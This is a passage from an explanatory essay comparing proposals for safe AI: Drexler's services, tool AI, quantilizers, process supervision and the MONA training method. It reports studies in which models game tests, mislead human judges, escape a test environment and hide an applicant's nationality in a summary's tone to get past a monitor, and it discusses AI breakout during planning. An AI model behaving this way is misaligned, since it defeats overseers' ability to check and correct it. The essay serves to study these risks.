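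One reader doubted that an organization with so many people could react fast enough to defeat a hostile AI. The reader also expected the parts to compete for bigger budgets even if each was mostly well behaved, and asked what the proposal added beyond giving AI tools to an ordinary organization. Another reader replied that AI systems could do most of the checking, so the process could run at machine speed. The second reader guessed that this would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware as a single system, and thought companies would pay for it where a mistake could bankrupt them. But the faster version has fewer points at which a person can refuse a plan, and much of the appeal of Drexler's proposal is that it leaves that choice to people.

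### Whether general agents win anyway

Ngo discussed the 2019 proposal with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he objects that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He still expected services to replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI.

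Ngo thought many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and gave writing his own post as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the post. He accepted that an AI might have parts, but he expected parts that emerge from training to outcompete parts that people can specify and understand. If any useful part counts as a service, he said, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service and still have a dangerous human.

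Ngo also asked who would combine the services for each new task. Town officials can do this for a footbridge, but a very complicated project might need an AI overseer that understands the world broadly and runs for a long time. An overseer with its own goal could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services as well. That only works if the divided overseer can compete with an undivided one, and he and Drexler disagree about whether it can.

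Competition could also push people out. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep one. It might end up with one combined system that has an open-ended instruction to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

Drexler doubts that leaders will give up their most important decisions. A missile defence system may have to react faster than a person can, but a national strategy usually develops over years. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also offer people several excellent options. Leaders therefore have good reason to keep their formal authority. It is less clear that they will use it, because someone who can't judge the options may approve whichever one the AI puts first.

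Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, found Drexler's picture appealing but had other doubts. A task like planning a defence against nuclear attack offers few past examples to learn from and seems to require common sense about many fields. Drexler answers that a system with that kind of common sense could still be a service. Alexander wondered whether agents would be easier to train, since a system that learns by practising in a simulated world might naturally develop drives of its own. He also wondered how far anyone can separate thinking from agency. Researchers choose what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to try first, and an AI that can do the same might outperform one that can't.

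Alexander therefore expected pressure to build general agents eventually. Ngo went further, arguing that agents would have a more efficient internal structure than services and work harder at improving themselves, and so would overtake them. He didn't think people could rely on global coordination to stop everyone from building agents.

Drexler answers that services could come first and help people prepare. He imagines rival teams of AI systems attacking and improving defence designs, followed by early deployment of surveillance and security systems strong enough to contain even a hostile superintelligence. This would also be a decisive plan, even if no single agent runs it, and whoever controls the surveillance could have enormous power.

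Drexler wants to reduce that danger through cooperation. In a May 2025 essay in his series *AI Prospects*, he argues that deep uncertainty about AI development and its military uses favours cooperative security over trying to win an arms race. Governments would let one another verify that their defences were defensive. If rivals have agreed to a plan, it can succeed without overpowering them, so violent plans would lose much of their advantage in likelihood of success. Their agreement would be very hard to get, and Drexler says that the human coordination may be difficult.

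### How the 2019 forecast has fared

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI introduced GPT-2, an early large language model. He pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. As of late 2026, a few general models do most of the tasks he had in mind, including translation, programming and mathematical research. They often work as agents, alone or in teams, and can finish projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Alexander had illustrated Drexler's vision by saying that nobody could ask a service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket. People now routinely take problems as different as those to the same model.

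The mistake was partly about efficiency. Drexler expected developers to strip out abilities that a task didn't need, and wrote in 2019 that a translation system would reliably lack the ability to guide a vehicle. But training one model on a huge range of material turned out to be a very good way to make it useful for each task. Ngo had come closer when he argued that people mostly use the same mental faculties for different tasks, and that it might be more efficient to combine AI services that also relied on mostly the same abilities. Drexler's own translation example fits this argument, since his ideal translator would know psychology, geophysics and engineering.

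In 2023 Drexler thought his general picture still fitted quite well, because people could adapt one general model to many limited roles. He admitted that language models weakened his argument that a general agent would be needlessly complicated, though he didn't think they refuted it. He also expected people to build general agents, although he saw little extra value in them. He found language models far from reassuring about safety, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate someone who wants power.

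Other parts of the forecast have been more accurate. Developers still generally train a model first and then run many copies that don't change themselves as they work. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces new AI systems, but they work inside companies, alongside people and other software, rather than as a single agent repeatedly rewriting itself.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that AI has continued to move in the direction he described. He says that systems with several components have become dominant, and that "agentic" products mostly organize work on particular tasks instead of pursuing goals of their own. He calls AI a resource, not a creature, and argues that training rewards models for doing tasks well, not for surviving. He still lists deceptive AI systems and human misuse as risks, but regards them as problems for engineers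 and governments to solve, not as inevitable results of making AI more capable.

In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) presents Drexler's work as a reason to think about the institutions people need to direct AI. But Clark also predicts that the internet will become a predator-prey ecology of people, AI agents and programs that collect data. A world with many competing agents is closer to Drexler's picture than to one in which a single AI dominates, but it is very different from an organization with budgets and reviewers.

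Ngo worried in 2019 that the idea of a service was too vague to apply to much more powerful AI. If an agent that works all day with full internet access counts as a service because it has a deadline, almost nothing could show that the forecast was wrong. A better test is whether anyone limits the agent's time, money and access, and whether someone independent checks its work. An agent that fixes a bug in an isolated copy of a program passes easily. One that runs an online business, with a bank account and instructions to make as much money as possible, is much closer to Ngo's company without a chief executive. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's recent essays, lists questions he leaves underexplored, including when people might still want agents.

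A general model's breadth of knowledge matters for decisive plans. A narrow specialist in chip chemistry couldn't plan a coup, but a general model working on chip chemistry has also read about coups, so keeping it to chemistry depends on its training, its instructions, its access and the people or systems that check its work. Drexler points out that human institutions have reached the Moon by dividing up and reviewing work, even though their staff have ambitions of their own. But those institutions have never had to supervise an employee who could outthink all its reviewers.

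## The case for tools that advise and do not act

In an open agency, people choose among plans that several AI systems have proposed and criticised. A simpler idea is to build one powerful AI and leave out the part that acts. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) proposed this while explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that would be good for humanity. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an AI would end in disaster more than 90 percent of the time, even if a hundred of the world's ablest people had checked the theory behind it. He said that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

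His model for something safer was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Misleading the driver would not raise a route's score, because the score depends on the route and not on whether the driver takes it.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely intermediate results and some other high-scoring actions. So if programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can replace the instruction "do it" with "explain it". Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all modern software. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent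 system has to consider and score its options before it acts on one.

Karnofsky used "tool AI" to mean an AGI that could answer questions in any field, though some writers use the term for a system that can do only one thing, such as play chess. Unlike an oracle, which people at the time mostly imagined as an agent locked in a box, his tool would have no goals. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He thought it could help so much with designing safe agents that all the earlier work on the problem would become pointless.

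Karnofsky had already heard three objections. Some people told him that AGI would come from a program that rewrites itself, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims, and suggested that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and deliver a new tool. Others said a tool would have to go out and collect data, which is a kind of action. He answered that it could work with the data it had, and tell people what else to collect and why. The last objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would ignore the institute's theory of safe goals too, so the world would need security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

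### What "display" leaves out

In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky said that "show the user a plan" is a short instruction in English, but a designer has to turn it into mathematics. It might become something like "choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs about the plan closest to the truth". A program that follows this instruction has to model the user and choose its output by the effect on the user's mind, so it is already doing a small search over actions aimed at a person.

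He also thought the comparison with Google Maps made planning look too easy. No program can score every possible plan for a hard problem. Even with a Rubik's Cube, where anyone can work out exactly what each move does, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by inventing new algorithms. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write code, so it could do a great deal between receiving a question and displaying an answer.

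The display might not help much. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring plans that people can understand also creates new problems. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that the patient will soon die whatever happens, the patient gives up on life, and the disease is gone at no cost.

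Karnofsky could fairly say that his tool would never do this, because it scores treatments and not the effects of its own reports. But the tool still has to choose one report out of many, and he didn't specify how.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. People mainly notice the programs that interact with them. He conceded that he had made little progress in saying precisely what anyone gains when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

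### Harm in the answer and harm during the search

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses tool AI in its tenth chapter and describes two ways it could fail. One is that the search returns something that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. In a real case he cites, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that such circuits normally need. The search found a circuit that seemed to work, but it was using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory.

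The other failure happens before there is any answer. A sophisticated program may plan its own search, deciding what to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. It could find that the search is most likely to succeed if it begins by acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt. Bostrom expects sufficiently capable software to come up with such plans, even though nobody gave it a goal beyond answering the question.

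The comment about a nanotechnology plan under the 2021 dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky makes the same division. Its booby-trapped plan is an example of Bostrom's bad answer, and its breakout is an example of his harmful search. The commenter also explains why a breakout is plausible. If the plan requires new insights, something has to choose which articles to read, learn more boron chemistry, and notice which lines of thought are productive. All of this is harmless while it stays inside the machine. But seizing more computers would also help with the boron chemistry, and the commenter knew of no way to guarantee that a powerful AI would stick to reading.

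These failures need different precautions. Reviewers who read the plan carefully might spot a booby trap, but they would be too late to prevent a breakout. Cutting the computer off from every network makes a breakout much harder, but it doesn't protect against a booby trap that the operators build themselves. Karnofsky's fixed set of data is the same kind of precaution. It gets less attractive as the questions get harder, because an AI that can run experiments and look things up will usually give better answers.

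Another reader thought the failure in Wentworth's fusion generator example was more central than either, since people are bad at asking for what they want. The commenter disagreed about which failure was most central but agreed that a safe system has to avoid all of them.

### Plans people approve and plans that work

An adviser can also do harm by manipulating the person it advises. If developers reward an AI whenever its advice leads to good results, the training favours persuasive advice as well as good advice, because advice that nobody follows leads to no results. In section 25 of his 2019 report, Drexler recommends that developers optimize advice for the results it would have if the client followed it, which removes the reward for persuading the client.

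The difference is easiest to see by writing out what each search maximizes:

- approval: P(adopted | shown)
- results overall: P(adopted | shown) × P(works | adopted)
- results if adopted: P(works | adopted)

Suppose a town wants flood protection and will have none if it rejects an AI's advice. The AI could recommend a river wall, with a report that is frank about the cost and the years of roadworks, or a set of pumps, with a cheerful report that doesn't mention how they perform in the worst storms.

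| What the search maximizes | River wall | Pumps | It picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 30% | 90% | Pumps |
| Results overall | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% | Pumps |
| Results if adopted | 80% | 40% | River wall |

The middle row matters most here because "maximize good results" sounds like a responsible instruction but still picks the worse plan with the misleading report. Drexler's criterion picks the wall but doesn't reward honesty. A frank report and a dishonest one about the same wall both score 80 percent, so something else has to make the report truthful. Drexler also expects competition to favour systems with perversely appealing messages, whatever criterion a careful designer would choose, since companies earn money from advice that customers like.

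Objectors think the criterion leaves out several things. In the discussion of the 2021 dialogue, one reader couldn't see why it would be so hard to ask for plans that would succeed if people carried them out. Another answered that somebody has to define success, and the definition will omit things people care about. The omissions may not matter for a narrow, well-understood request, but they could be fatal for a pivotal act, which is large, hard to reverse and affects everything people value. In the flood example, a wall that protects the town perfectly might send the water into the next town.

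The first reader then suggested a way around this. People could reward good answers while they can still understand them, and if the AI's competence carries over to questions they can't follow, its good intentions might too. The reply was that almost any hard, long-term task rewards competence, but very few ways of giving rewards reliably favour what people want. An AI can learn to satisfy the reward process instead. This partly persuaded the first reader, who also worried about people, since they often behave worse once they have a lot of power.

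Manipulation can also return at a later step. Drexler's criterion assumes that the client adopts the plan, but a plan that takes five years needs officials, suppliers and voters to keep cooperating. If misleading them makes a plan more likely to work, the search will favour plans that mislead them. Designers could assume everyone's cooperation at every step, but then they would get plans that fail as soon as somebody refuses.

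*Tools want to become agents* points out another problem. A planner looks for the best use of its owner's resources, which include the planner itself, and it may be far better than anyone else at carrying out complicated work. So the best plan may be to let the AI run things. This plan involves no trickery and might be the most likely to work if adopted. A search using Drexler's criterion would then rank it first, and the owner would have to turn it down knowing that every alternative is worse. An owner racing other laboratories would find that hard.

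### Whether people can check a decisive plan

All of this matters more if people can't recognise a bad plan, and Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that they can't. He says that no AI output is both strong enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. The output would take effect through a huge world that people only partly understand, and the AI will have considered options that never occurred to them. He writes that he would accept a powerful AI that did the job with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't demanding near-certainty.

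In his exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky gave the example of megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms with tiny manipulators, which no human could review. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, also expects the AI to propose something well beyond human understanding, and he asks his readers how good they are at reading nanomachine schematics. He had found Drexler's case for tools convincing until this dialogue changed his mind.

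In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, calls Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says it doesn't fit experience in research and development, where checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field. He has in mind outputs such as contributions to alignment research. An ordinary engineer can confirm that a clever design works even if they couldn't have come up with it.

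I think each of them is right about a different kind of output. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking 83 × 97 takes less than a minute. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line if somebody writes it in a suitable formal language. In these cases the reviewer knows what to look for. With a nanomachine plan, the reviewer also has to establish that it does nothing else that would be terrible, which means thinking of every way it could go wrong. A plan to stop rival AI projects depends on how governments will react, which nobody can test in advance.

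So a laboratory might ask only for checkable help with alignment, and use it to build a system it can trust with harder requests. This is probably the best version of the tool proposal, and it's close to what Karnofsky had in mind. But he also quotes a relevant warning from cryptography, where people often prove that a system is secure and later find that the proof contains an error or uses the wrong definition of "secure". Even if a computer rules out errors in the proof, someone still has to judge whether the definition is right.

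The value of checking also depends on where the plans come from. In terms of odds,

odds of harm after approval = odds before × (share of harmful plans approved / share of harmless plans approved).

If reviewers approve 10 percent of harmful plans and 80 percent of harmless ones, their approval cuts the odds that a plan is harmful by a factor of eight. If 2 percent of the successful plans were harmful before review, as with the invented human teams earlier, only about a quarter of a percent of the approved plans are. If the odds of harm were 1,000 to 1, as in the length-weighted draw, they are still 125 to 1 after approval. Competent reviewers are therefore very useful when the planner is mostly trustworthy, but they would have to be far better than this to make a nearly always dangerous planner safe to use.

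### What happens when weaker judges assess stronger systems

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested how well people and weaker language models judge the work of stronger ones. Two models that could read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it, and judges who couldn't read the story had to choose the right answer. Human judges got 88 percent right, compared with 60 percent without the debate, and weaker models got 76 percent, compared with 48. This supports Christiano, because the judges reached answers they could not have worked out alone. But the setting made judging easier, since one debater always defended the correct answer and the judges could see which quotations really came from the story.

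The results are worse when a model learns from the judges' approval. Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model with a standard method that rewards answers people rate highly. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers were correct. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks, though nobody had asked it to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. This training corresponds to the search for approval in the flood example, which picks the pumps.

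Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that is trying to get past it. They measured general ability in Elo points, the scale chess players use. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would be expected to take about 91 percent of the points, they estimated these success rates for the overseer:

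| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about spotting liars | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures account for chains of overseers, in which a weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one, and so on. The rates fall further at larger capability gaps.

None of these experiments closely resembles a review of a decisive plan. A government would spend more than ten minutes on one and could hire thousands of specialists. But the planner might be much further ahead of its reviewers than 400 points, and a single wrong approval could be disastrous. The differences between the games seem to me more informative than any one number. Debate did about five times as well as the search for backdoors, so whether people can check a stronger system depends heavily on what they are checking and what help they have. Reading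 a decisive plan for hidden traps looks more like searching for backdoors than like debate.

Shah hopes that systems that only give advice stay safe up to a higher level of ability than systems that act. Even imperfect checking gives this hope some support, because to succeed, a harmful plan has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads.

### Scientist AI

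Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has revived the idea of tool AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to explain what people have observed. The other uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer. Both parts are supposed to track their uncertainty, so that the system doesn't settle on one theory when several fit the evidence.

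Karnofsky's tool searches for the best action and then describes it, while the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose only has to estimate what is true. If someone asks whether a new drug will damage the liver, it might answer that there is a 3 percent chance, and it is not rewarded for pleasing the person who asked. Bengio and colleagues contrast Scientist AI with systems that learn to imitate people or win their approval. They want to use it to help with research, including on AI safety, and as a guardrail for other people's agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was too high.

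In June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Its work is far behind the strongest systems, which in late 2026 are still general models that companies train to work as agents.

Even a perfectly honest predictor can become part of a planner. A short program could generate a million plans, use the predictor to estimate each one's chance of success, and keep the highest-scoring plan. This program plays the same role as Yudkowsky's one line of code outside the hypothetical planner. The predictor makes the loop safer than an outcome pump, because the program can also use it to estimate how likely each plan is to kill people and reject the dangerous ones. But someone has to think of checking for danger, which Wentworth's inventor failed to do. The program will also tend to pick plans whose chances the predictor has overestimated, because overestimates raise a plan's ranking.

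Predictions can also change the events they describe. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists Bostrom's related worry that an oracle can make its questions easier to answer by making the world simpler or bringing it under control. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. That removes the incentive to do so, but the answers then describe a slightly different world from the one people live in.

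A good predictor may also need a very good model of agents. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines asking a perfect text predictor to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did next. To get the story right, the predictor must contain an accurate model of such a mind. He thinks that is less alarming than an agent that is trying to get out, but he worries that training for reward might accidentally connect that model to the system's outputs. He says he can't tell whether the chance is 50 percent or 99. Bengio's design is meant to reduce this risk by training the system to explain human writing instead of continuing it. Whether such a system can match the ones that imitate people is an open engineering question.

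### Why developers build agents anyway

A tool could be safe and still lose to agents in the market. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this will happen because agents will be cheaper and more intelligent.

The argument about cost starts from the time that people take. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. In general,

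largest possible speed-up while the person stays = 1 / (share of the time the person takes).

As the software improves, the person takes up a larger share of the total time, and removing them becomes more tempting. They may also stop being useful. Chess players used to compete in teams with computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer did most of the playing, and the human helped win games by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern's essay, human partners' mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People who follow the machine's advice for long enough also lose the skill they would need to correct it.

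*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* concludes that the best agents will give better answers than the best tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always choose only to communicate, provided it learns when acting doesn't help. It can also choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think. For example, a clinical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need, and the paper gives many similar examples from machine learning. If that conclusion is right, asking only for advice doesn't remove the pressure to build agents, because an agent may be the best source of advice.

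The essay also questions whether Google Maps was ever only a tool. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic it is predicting. Sending each driver along the fastest route can even make everyone slower.

One reply is that agents and tools will specialise. On this view, most of the intelligence comes from very large models that learn to predict fixed data, and the agent is a thin layer on top. That describes the language models of the early 2020s fairly well, but the agent layer was easy to add. Within weeks of gaining access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone had connected it to a computer's command line to see what it would do on its own.

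*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that companies can't reliably get docile tools just by wanting them, because training for effectiveness tends to produce systems that take initiative. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It adds that agents are also spreading for a simpler reason, customer demand.

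Gwern has mostly been proved right, as the leading companies now all sell agents. Karnofsky was right that programmers could run the same system as a tool or as an agent, since the same model often does both, answering questions in a chat window and running an agent. But he was wrong to expect that advanced AI would normally run as a tool.

Users also tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They were still supervising, but had moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong. That works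 well for software they can restore, but badly for anything they can't undo.

The pressure to save time by removing human reviewers is weaker for a decisive plan than for a trading program. If an AI takes ten weeks to work out a plan and people take one week to review it, removing the reviewers saves only one week out of eleven. A laboratory that believes it is three months ahead of its rivals could accept that delay. Giving up an agent's advantage in finding the plan would be harder, and reviewing the result properly in a week would be harder still.

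## Limiting how hard, and for what, a search selects

Review would matter less if the planner rarely proposed anything terrible. Developers can work toward that by making the search select less strongly or by having it select for something safer than success.

### Drawing from the top instead of taking the best

A maximizer always takes the option with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an AI that is scored only on how much money it wins on the stock market. Such an AI has no reason to avoid a winning strategy that also crashes the market. The example comes from Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, who proposed a milder design, the quantilizer.

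A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the plans a good engineering team would write. It ranks the plans by how well they are expected to achieve the goal, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one at random. If *q* is 1 percent, a program could collect 10,000 plans from a model that imitates engineers, score them all, and pick one of the best 100 at random.

The lottery puts a limit on the risk. The plans in the top fraction had a combined probability of *q* in the base distribution. The quantilizer gives them all of the probability without changing their relative chances, so each becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other plan becomes impossible. Since no plan gains by more than that factor, adding up the harm over all plans gives

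expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the base distribution.

To use this bound, people have to trust the base distribution, but they don't have to know which plans are harmful or why. A maximizer has no comparable limit, because it may always choose a plan that the engineers would have written once in a trillion attempts. The bound also requires that harm never be measured as negative. Otherwise, the benefits of good plans could cancel the harm of bad ones, and the average harm for the base distribution might be zero even though the quantilizer drew only bad plans.

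Suppose one of the engineers' plans in a million is catastrophic, and *q* is 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, every catastrophic plan is in the top fraction, and the risk is 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁴, or 1 percent. Now suppose that only one plan in a billion would achieve the goal. Even if the ranking puts the plans that work at the very top, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 in 10,000 will almost never draw one:

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Selection strength | Highest possible risk of catastrophe | Chance that the plan works |
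|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.01% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | No limit | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 bits | No limit | Certain |

In the last row the formula gives a "probability" of 1,000, which rules nothing out. A laboratory with this goal can choose a safe setting or a useful one, but not one that is both.

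The protection therefore weakens as the goal becomes harder for people to achieve. If one plan in a hundred would work, a quantilizer can find it and remain almost as safe as the engineers. A decisive plan is probably much rarer than that, at least if Yudkowsky is right that somebody would already have thought of an easy one.

Losing the bound doesn't prove the plan is dangerous, though. In the earlier invented example, human teams wrote one harmful plan for every thousand harmless ones, and the harm rate given success was 2 percent. If one harmless plan in 10,000 succeeds, a quantilizer that keeps only the successes has a *q* of about 1 in 10,000. The bound is then about ten, which is no protection, but the true risk is still 2 percent. The laboratory can't know this without knowing how much harmful steps help a plan succeed.

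A search can also easily select more strongly than intended. Someone might draw 100,000 plans from a quantilizer set to 1 in 10,000 and keep the best of them. That adds about 16.6 bits of selection to the original 13.3, for a total of roughly one in a billion. Or a planner might build a plan in 20 steps, each time choosing from the better half of what an engineer might do next. Each choice is mild, but the full sequence can be about a million times as likely as it would be if engineers had made the choices.

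The base distribution is also hard to trust. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one plan in a million is catastrophic, reviewers would have to examine about three million plans without finding a catastrophic one, and they would have to be able to recognise one. Engineers' good record on bridges and software would be weak evidence of safety, because the same engineers might write much more harmful plans if asked to stop every rival AI project.

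### Judging the steps instead of the result

Taylor's design still selects plans by the usual standard, how well each is expected to achieve its goal, but does so less strongly. Ought (2022), the nonprofit that was building the AI research assistant Elicit, would change the standard. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes a spectrum. At one end, developers train a system as a whole and judge it by its final results. At the other, they break the task into steps that people understand and judge the reasoning at each step.

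Ought's example is an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train it on the company's later returns, so that it learns to do whatever looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. A compromise is to imitate human decisions but use an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among several that look about equally good. This resembles a quantilizer, because the predictor is only used to choose among options that people already find reasonable. Ought also places Drexler's services somewhere in the middle, because people define each service's role but may train it on its results.

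Ought gives a practical argument and a safety argument for supervising the process. The practical argument is that many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, don't provide results to train on, or don't provide them in time. A decisive plan is an extreme case, since nobody can carry out many of them and reward the planner for the ones that worked. The safety argument is that a system trained on results may learn to game how they are measured, with catastrophic consequences if the system is powerful.

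One objection in the LessWrong discussion of Ought's post was that supervision takes a lot of people's time, which might be better spent specifying the desired outcome than designing and improving a complicated process. That seems right for a task like sorting a list, where a short test shows whether the result is correct. It is less convincing for a plan to prevent catastrophic AI, because Wentworth and his critics disagree partly about how much a specification would leave out. But a process can also leave things out, since steps that each look sound may still do harm in combination.

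### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The senior author, Rohin Shah, had summarised the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

The method modifies reinforcement learning, in which a system tries various actions and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Ordinarily, an action gets credit for rewards that come later as well:

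credit for a step = reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after that + …

As in the power-seeking theorems, γ sets how much later rewards count. This is how a system learns to prepare something at the start of a task that pays off at the end, including ways to cheat. MONA removes the later terms and puts a judgment in their place:

credit for a step = reward now + overseer's approval of the step.

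The overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task without seeing the outcome. Training uses that estimate and treats the next step separately. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all its future rewards, but a MONA agent only the current reward and the approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by fooling the overseer about the current step, like the planner that recommended pumps for flood protection with a misleading report.

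Their experiments compare MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to one point for valid and correct tests and up to one for code that passed, but nothing for tests that covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. This pattern held across ten training runs. The starting behaviour was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer. Otherwise it was too good at such problems to leave much room for learning.

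In the loan task, the same kind of model had a stronger incentive to break the rules. It had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone whether to lend. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and their nationality 100 percent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the decisions became more accurate than was possible without knowing the nationality.

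The model encoded the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Models trained with MONA didn't do this in any of five runs, and their decisions were about as good as they could be without the nationality.

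In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and still encoded it, which is evidence that the penalty wasn't what caused the model to hide it. The reward for accurate decisions was enough to produce the hidden signal. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training began, and that this shaped what it learned.

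The last setting is a simple grid in which an agent pushes two boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score about one point. An agent that plans far enough ahead uses one box to block the camera, then pushes both in. The researchers varied how many future steps the training took into account. With longer horizons, the agent cheated more often. With a horizon of one step, as in MONA, it didn't cheat, though it needed good guidance from the overseer to finish the task. When the researchers added errors to the guidance, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but at some horizons it still did well without cheating.

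### What the approval can be based on

MONA depends on keeping real results out of the approval. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. This told the overseer whether a summary was useful, but the model soon learned to convey the nationality to the copy through the summary's tone, and the cheating came back.

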